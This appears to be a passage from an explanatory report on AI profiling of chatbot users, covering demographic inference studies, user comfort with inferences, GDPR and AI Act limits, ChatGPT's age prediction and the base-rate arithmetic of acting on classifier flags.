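| Age bracket (four options) | .51 | .48 | .23 |

For the typical user whose gender or country the model identified correctly and consistently, the first 5% of messages was enough. Deleting old conversations may therefore do little to hide these details. Dispositions seem harder to infer, since the study of ChatGPT users' personalities reported at most 60% accuracy.

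The model's errors were systematic. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found that it often took technical subjects as a sign that the user was male or Western. It recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. The method can therefore expose people who fit a stereotype and misdescribe people who don't.

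The country figure probably overstates what could be learned from a well-redacted log. The instructions for removing messages covered age, gender, family role, religion and background, but not where someone lives, so a message that mentioned a home city could have stayed in. Zaman and Garimella used software that detects place names for a separate audit, but their description of the methods doesn't mention removing the names it found. Many of the Brazilians would also have been identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese. These problems matter less for gender, where the model still did clearly better than the simpler methods.

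### Which inferences users accept

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated inferences about themselves. The researchers' software took up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations, extracted facts from up to four messages in each, and made inferences about their personality, relationships and goals, among other things. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They chose half of these, and the software chose the rest from those it classed as most sensitive.

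Participants rated 77% of the 215 conclusions as accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion, and conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising averaged only 1.7. Participants also thought that about one in seven of the accurate conclusions were not useful for the system to know.

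Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the conclusion. It averaged 3.75 when ChatGPT would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it and 2.34 when other companies' tools would act on it. They were least willing to share conclusions about their relationships and most willing to share those about their interests.

Participants wanted to be able to correct mistakes, restrict who could use the software's conclusions about them, and let some of those conclusions expire. Several of the mistakes came from treating a single occasion as a disposition. For instance, the software inferred that one participant was interested in acting because they had brainstormed ideas for a course. Another participant complained that it treated something mentioned once as "a large core memory".

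The 77% doesn't show that the software could tell users apart, because Monteiro and colleagues did not check whether participants would also have rated conclusions about other people as accurate. The study also had few participants, and they were familiar with AI and willing to upload their chats, so people in general may be less comfortable. The study is more useful for its comparisons, such as the large difference between ChatGPT and advertisers, because the same people rated the same conclusions.

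### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests, reliability or behaviour. Estimating how curt a user is counts as profiling. The regulation allows profiling, but the operator needs a legal basis for it and must use only the data that the purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and the operator often needs explicit consent to use them. If a user objects to profiling for direct marketing, the operator must stop.

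Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Softening the tone of a reply is unlikely to count as significant, but closing an account that someone needs for work might.

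Article 22 still applies when an employee routinely approves the system's decisions, according to European regulators' guidelines on profiling. It may also apply to an operator that sells the score to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it.

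Under the regulators' guidelines, people's rights to correction and erasure cover the profile itself as well as the data behind it, so Zaman and Garimella go too far when they write that data protection law offers almost no protection against inferences. These rights are hard to use in practice, however, because a user has to know that an entry in the profile exists, and it is difficult to prove that a probability is wrong.

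The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but removing names doesn't always make data anonymous. The legal test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Inferring that a writer is a young man in Nigeria doesn't identify him, but it may help someone do so when combined with other details.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It covers private companies as well as public authorities.

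An operator that uses a curtness score to adjust its replies would therefore not break this rule. The ban would probably apply if a landlord used the score to turn down tenants, because the context would be unrelated. Suspending an account for repeated fraud is probably proportionate, while suspending it for a few rude messages may not be.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already uses a model to estimate, partly from account behaviour, whether each user of ChatGPT's consumer plans is under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the model in January. Its inputs are how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it applies the protections for minors, which reduce exposure to material such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay.

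The system is still in use. Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a teen version of ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may also consider the general topics a user discusses. Its predictions can change over time and can override a date of birth the user has already given.

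Adults misclassified as teens can appeal by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes them within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. However, its help page says that adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction moved them into the teen version, but that access to verification otherwise varies by account. People can also object by email. An adult who wants a quick correction may therefore have to give Persona more sensitive data than the model used to predict their age.

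OpenAI gives no error rate in either announcement or on the help page. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports adults being stuck in the teen version, but these anecdotes can't show how common that error is.

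In outside testing for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered accounts as adults, used them over many days and told the chatbot that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. The testers were presumably adults, and their other behaviour may have suggested they were adults, so the result doesn't show how often the system misses real children. But it suggests that the system can give a stated age less weight than the rest of the record. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) similarly found that chatbots could estimate age but took no action when they identified children.

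### Acting on a flag

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose 1% of users have a trait, such as a lasting risk of self-harm. A classifier flags 90% of the users who have the trait (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
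|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Don't have it | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged users, or about 15%, have the trait. For 90% of flagged users to have it, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

The classifier wrongly flags between five and six users for each one it flags correctly. Acting on a flag is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit to one user with the trait outweighs the harm to five or six without it. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, but restricting an account or telling an employer does not.

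When a trait is more common, a smaller share of flags are false alarms. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to minors, and an age classifier misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. About a third of the users it flags would be adults. This may be acceptable if the restrictions are mild and the appeal process works, but not if adults have no way to appeal.

An operator can also look for more evidence before acting. If a second classifier with the same accuracy checks the 5,850 flagged users and its errors are independent, it will flag 810 of those with the trait and about 248 of the others, so 77% of the users flagged twice will have the trait. But if a crime novelist's plots trigger the first classifier, they will probably trigger the second too. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 25% of the users flagged twice will have the trait. More months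 of the novelist's conversations won't help either, because they will contain more plots. Asking the user or having a person review the conversations could correct this kind of error, although human review intrudes further on privacy.

The profile should record the probability, the evidence and the date rather than a label such as "at risk". Someone who reads only the label a year later may treat a 15% chance as an established fact.

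The opposite mistake is to ignore an urgent message because the user's history gives no cause for concern. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than a dozen new accounts to test ChatGPT's alerts to parents. In conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. Two accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in total. The Institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teenager writes.

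Other explanations are possible. The two older accounts had sent 792 messages that psychiatrists judged serious enough to warrant crisis resources, or about 200 for each alert, so a dozen short conversations might produce none by chance. OpenAI also told the Institute that alerts work only after parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours, and only some of the new accounts met this condition. Whatever the cause, a parent would not have learned about the first crisis in time. An explicit statement that someone plans to end their life is much stronger evidence of present danger than months of homework questions are of safety, so an operator should act on it whatever the profile contains.
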